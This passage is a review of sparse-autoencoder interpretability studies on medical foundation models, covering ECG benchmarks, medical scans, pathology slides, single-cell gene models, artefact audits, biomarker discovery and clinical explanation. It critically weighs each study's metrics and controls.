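An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) compared six networks pretrained on large collections of ECGs. They trained the same set of BatchTopK autoencoders on each network because dictionary size and sparsity affect every score. They used five dictionary sizes, from 768 to 24,576 features, at five depths and with three random seeds, for a total of 450 autoencoders across the six networks. Each ECG activated 96 features on average. They mainly used 21,799 ECGs from the public PTB-XL collection, with 49 measured concepts, such as heart rate and the duration of the QRS complex (the sharp spike in each heartbeat).

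They report three kinds of score separately:

- **Reconstruction** is the explained variance.
- **Clinical match** is how well single features follow the measurements. For each measurement, they picked the feature with the strongest correlation in a sample of training records, then calculated that feature's correlation in new patients.
- **Reproducibility** is how similar the most active features are when training starts from another seed.

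Accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to which model has the most clinically readable features. On PTB-XL, HuBERT-ECG had the highest explained variance, 0.985, but ranked fifth on clinical match, with an average correlation of 0.272. ECG-JEPA ranked first on clinical match, with 0.351.

Duan and Qiu repeated the experiment on 100,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, using seven measurements instead of 49:

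| Model | Explained variance | Clinical match | Feature stability | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.958 | 0.295 | 0.366 | 0.718 |
| CSFM | 0.979 | 0.261 | 0.293 | 0.778 |
| ECG-FM | 0.955 | 0.282 | 0.378 | 0.702 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.985 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.748 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.990 | 0.279 | 0.323 | 0.762 |
| ST-MEM | 0.960 | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.760 |

Feature stability compares matched features one at a time, by cosine similarity. Subspace overlap compares the subspaces that two sets of features span. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Matched features have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but both pairs span the same plane, so the overlap is 1. Similarly, the ECG dictionaries trained from different seeds span much the same subspace but divide it into different features, as in GPT-2. A feature labelled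 "QRS duration" may therefore have no counterpart after retraining.

Duan and Qiu conclude that the subspace is the more stable unit to interpret. But it can contain up to 256 directions, and nobody can give it a single label. The overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because two random sets of 256 directions in a 768-dimensional space overlap by about a third under the usual definition. Any two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations well must also share the directions along which the activations vary most.

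### Random directions and plain coordinates

As a control, Duan and Qiu replaced the learned features with random directions and kept the rest of the procedure the same. With 6,144 features, the average correlation with the 49 measurements ranged across the six models from 0.27 to 0.34 for learned features and from 0.19 to 0.29 for random directions. The average was higher for learned features in every model, so training the dictionary helps.

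However, single coordinates of the dense representation did better than the sparse features in every model, with average correlations between 0.30 and 0.42, even though there were only 768 coordinates to choose from. Antal and colleagues' results on patient records are consistent with this.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse features. If 96 of 6,144 features are active on each ECG, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of ECGs, while every ECG has a heart rate. If heart rates follow a bell curve, even a yes-or-no feature that picks out exactly the 1.6% of patients with the highest heart rates would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with heart rate. The low scores may partly reflect how hard it is to represent graded quantities with rarely active features. A plain coordinate is still the better choice for a researcher who wants to read heart rate from one number.

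Editing sparse features had smaller side effects than editing plain coordinates. Duan and Qiu changed five sparse features or five plain coordinates until the output of a probe for one measurement changed by a set amount. The outputs of probes for other kinds of measurement changed 0.7 to 1.1 times as much as the target with sparse features, and 1.3 to 2.1 times as much with plain coordinates. Sparse features had the advantage in all five models that qualified for the test, but only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements qualified in each model. The test measured changes in probe outputs, which may not match changes in a model's diagnoses.

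Larger dictionaries brought no clear benefit. Average explained variance on PTB-XL fell from 0.968 with 768 features to 0.948 with 24,576, and 60% of the features in the largest dictionaries were dead. ECG models may not store many more concepts than they have dimensions, or the largest dictionaries may have needed more training.

### Scans and tissue slides

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, studied BiomedParse, a model built for medical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI slices and tested how well the features classified anatomy. Ten features recovered 87.8% of the dense representation's AUC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3.

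These percentages overstate how much performance the features recover, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. BiomedParse's dense representation scored 0.907, so guessing would "recover" 55% of its performance. Ten features scored about 0.80. They recovered about 73% of the above-chance performance for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3.

Wesp and colleagues also ran the procedure on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The dictionaries from this copy explained up to 91.5% of the variance, but their AUC never exceeded 0.651. The anatomical information therefore comes largely from the model's training. The study did not compare the sparse autoencoder features with ten principal components or ten plain coordinates, so it cannot show that a sparse autoencoder is the best way to extract that information.

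A vision-language model wrote labels for the 100 most coherent features from each of two models, DINOv3 and BiomedParse. A separate run of the same vision-language model then tried to pick the right label for each feature from five options. It picked correctly for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features, where guessing would average 20. The test was fairly easy, because the second run was given the same images the first had used to write the label, and the wrong labels came from randomly chosen features. No clinicians rated the features, and the scans did not include disease cases.

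Research on tissue slides has come closer to questions of diagnosis. *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a preliminary study of a small image transformer pretrained on slides. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* (NeurIPS 2025) reports single features that correlate strongly with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes in an image. A model pretrained on ordinary photographs had no such features, which suggests that they depend on pathology training. This control tests the model, but testing the autoencoder requires comparing its features with the pathology model's own coordinates.

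In *Histoscope*, two pathologists, working blind, rated sets of images that activated features of the pathology model UNI, and judged 82% of the sets to show a single concept. They also accepted 32 of 38 features that the software had classed as polysemantic, mostly because one tissue pattern can occur in several diagnoses. The ratings support the labels, but measuring how much the autoencoder contributed would require the same pathologists to rate plain coordinates too.

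*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) replaces such judgements with a measurement. It compares each feature with cell types identified from gene activity in the same piece of tissue and penalises features that also respond to other cells.

### Cells and genes

Single-cell models take as input the activity of thousands of genes in one cell, usually with one token per gene. Researchers name a feature by listing the genes that activate it most and checking whether genes from a known group, such as those for cell division, appear in the list more often than expected by chance. If so, they count the feature as annotated.

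*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports that about 64% of sparse features in AIDO.Cell could be annotated, compared with about 34% of the dense activations. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a "viral defence" feature, gene activity changed in the expected directions.

Yanovsky's *Dissecting AIDO.Cell* (2026) is a public log of thesis research on the same model. One post, *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), compares the sparse features with independent component analysis, a simpler, older method that splits data into statistically independent directions. The two methods gave almost equally specific annotations. Yanovsky concludes that the sparse features are more specific than raw activations but not more specific than every other decomposition.

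Kendiukhov (2026) trained dictionaries on every layer of two other models, Geneformer and scGPT, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's could be annotated. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Kendiukhov reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are "invisible" to SVD and takes this as evidence of massive superposition.

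That conclusion does not follow. Kendiukhov compared about 4,600 features per layer with only the top 50 SVD directions, and counted a match when the cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. Two nearly perpendicular features cannot both match the same direction, so at most 50 features per layer, about 1%, could have matched. The complete set of SVD directions would also reconstruct the activations perfectly. The total of 82,525 features is a sum over 18 layers, and Kendiukhov chose the dictionary size for each layer, so the total is not a count of the concepts in the model.

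The ablations are better evidence that Geneformer uses some of these features. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-annotated features one at a time, and the effect on genes that matched the removed feature's annotation was a median of 2.36 times the effect on other genes.

Kendiukhov ran a harder test of whether the features capture which genes control which others, using data from experiments that silence chosen genes in living cells. The features responded specifically to a transcription factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors tested. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off. Training the dictionary on cells from several tissues raised this to 5 of 48. Most of the features seem to reflect which genes are active together, and a well-annotated feature does not guarantee that the model has learned a biological cause.

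### Auditing a model for artefacts

An audit looks for signals in a model that come from how the data were collected. Tissue slides are a good test because different scanners produce different colours and textures. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that pathology models still show scanner bias. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reports that its model becomes robust to scanner type in deeper layers, though some scanner effect may remain.

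*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) measured the activity of 69 named features in images of prostate tumour tissue. Gleason grading rates the severity of prostate cancer from the shape of its glands. The named features accounted for 38% to 45% of all feature activity in every set of images except those from a Hamamatsu scanner, where the share was 31%. Reconstruction error was no higher on the Hamamatsu images than on those from the other two scanners, so checking it alone would have missed the shift. The lower share is a reason to check the grades from that scanner, but it does not prove that they are worse.

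Simpler methods can be enough when someone already suspects that the scanner affects a model's activations. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) used principal component analysis to reduce the activations of the pathology model H-Optimus-0 to two dimensions. The images from each scanner formed a separate cloud, and the clouds had similar shapes, which suggests that changing scanners mostly shifts all the activations in one direction.

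Features are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the placeholder date in UK Biobank. They can also help fix the problems they reveal. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, also presented at ICLR 2026, found technical signals in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer, and reduced them by editing features while preserving the main biological signal.

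Auditing has the best support of the three uses. Researchers can confirm a suspected artefact by changing the input, without relying on the dictionary. But an audit that finds no problems does not show that the model has none, because dictionaries miss concepts.

### Finding new scientific hypotheses

The largest attempt to find new medical knowledge this way is a system called Glyph. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied it to 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. Three existing models turned each patient's scans, radiology reports and laboratory results into vectors, and a separate sparse autoencoder split each kind of vector into features. The search then went as follows:

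1. Using 14,652 patients from one site, they tested 4,285 features against 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan. This gave 604,185 pairs.
2. To allow for so many tests, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of pairs, which gives 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. They kept 4,463 associations with a higher risk, involving 397 features.
3. They tested these associations in other patients. In new patients from the same site 69.3% held up, as did 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, where they tested only the scan and report features, 54.7% did.
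4. They adjusted each association for age, sex, smoking and other basic characteristics, and for up to ten related features. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained.

The last step shows why a feature that predicts disease may not be a useful marker. A feature for ascites, or fluid in the abdomen, predicted 68 diagnoses before adjustment but only 14 afterwards. Cirrhosis can cause both ascites and liver cancer, so ascites can predict the cancer without contributing to it. The adjustment cannot rule out the influence of unmeasured factors, and some of the "future" diseases may already have been present but undiagnosed.

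Some results suggest that the scans contain information missing from the written reports. Holland and colleagues combined five scan features for hardened or calcified arteries. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined measure was associated with 2.28 times the odds of later dementia, or 1.41 times after adjustment for known cardiovascular risks. The corresponding features from radiology reports were associated with 1.61 times the odds before adjustment and showed no clear association afterwards.

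The most intriguing candidate is a scan feature that predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 after adjustment. Patients whose scans activate it have often had their gallbladder removed, but this did not explain the associations. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a previously unrecognised sign of disease. It could also be a mixture of several signs of poor health. Until someone can describe the pattern, doctors cannot look for it without the model.

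Holland and colleagues also compared their features with 411 markers from published research. For 21 diagnoses, adding ten Glyph features per diagnosis to the published markers raised average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. AUC did not improve significantly for dementia or Alzheimer's disease. The gain shows that the models' vectors contain information beyond those markers, but not that a sparse autoencoder is needed to extract it. Testing that would require putting plain coordinates or principal components through the same search.

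A smaller study, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, examined how a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease. The classifier was built on Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that reads fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. The researchers estimated which sparse features mattered most to the classifier and found that nine accounted for most of its performance. All nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments, whereas most earlier research had focused on methylation, a chemical modification of DNA.

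They then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone, using data from 81 people, and tested it on 25 people from another study. The simple classifier did not need Pleiades or the sparse autoencoder:

| Input to the simple classifier | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
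| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result is promising, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that fragment length predicts better than methylation. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length could reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. A probe had already shown that fragment length was easy to read from Pleiades, and the sparse features added evidence that the classifier relied on it.

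Both studies support Peng and colleagues' case for using sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses. Neither has yet established a new disease marker, which would require larger studies that follow patients forward in time.

### Explaining a prediction to a clinician

Using features to explain a single prediction is harder to justify than using them for audits or hypotheses, because a doctor may act on the explanation immediately. An audit can be useful even if it finds only one fault, and a hypothesis can turn out to be wrong without harming anyone.

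In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known objection, that existing explanation methods were unlikely to improve decisions about individual patients. For example, a heat map on a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model detected there. A doctor who sees signs of pneumonia in that area may assume that the model detected the same signs. This can be falsely reassuring, because the heat map can look just as sensible when the prediction is wrong. They recommended thoroughly testing a model's predictions, including at other hospitals, as a more direct way to improve safety.

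Defenders of sparse features can reply that a feature identifies what the model detected, while a heat map shows only where. Margetis (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, imagines a language model that recommends an unsafe drug. Its features might show whether it failed to account for an allergy or relied on a false association. Wesp and colleagues add that doctors must justify their decisions and document their reasoning. Testing alone does not meet this need, because it measures how often a model is right but does not explain its conclusion about a particular patient.

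The reply answers the complaint about heat maps but does not solve the problem of false reassurance. Suppose a model predicts heart failure and its active features include "fluid in the lungs" and "enlarged heart". A doctor will find this convincing, but both features could also be active when the patient has kidney failure and the prediction is wrong. The labels may be inaccurate too. Margetis notes that doctors could label a feature that responds to chest pain, ST segments (part of the ECG) and troponin either "myocardial infarction" or "unstable angina", which are different diagnoses. Margetis therefore describes sparse autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after the fact, which cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Ghassemi and colleagues take a similar position, objecting mainly to relying on explanations for individual patients.

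None of the studies discussed here tested whether features changed a clinical decision. Pathologists rated the features in *Histoscope*, and clinicians rated Yeo and colleagues' time-window features. Holland and colleagues only illustrate how Glyph could explain one patient's risk. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to see a prediction alone, a prediction with sparse features, or a prediction with a standard attribution method, and would include cases where the model is wrong. If the features help, doctors who see them should reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the correct ones.
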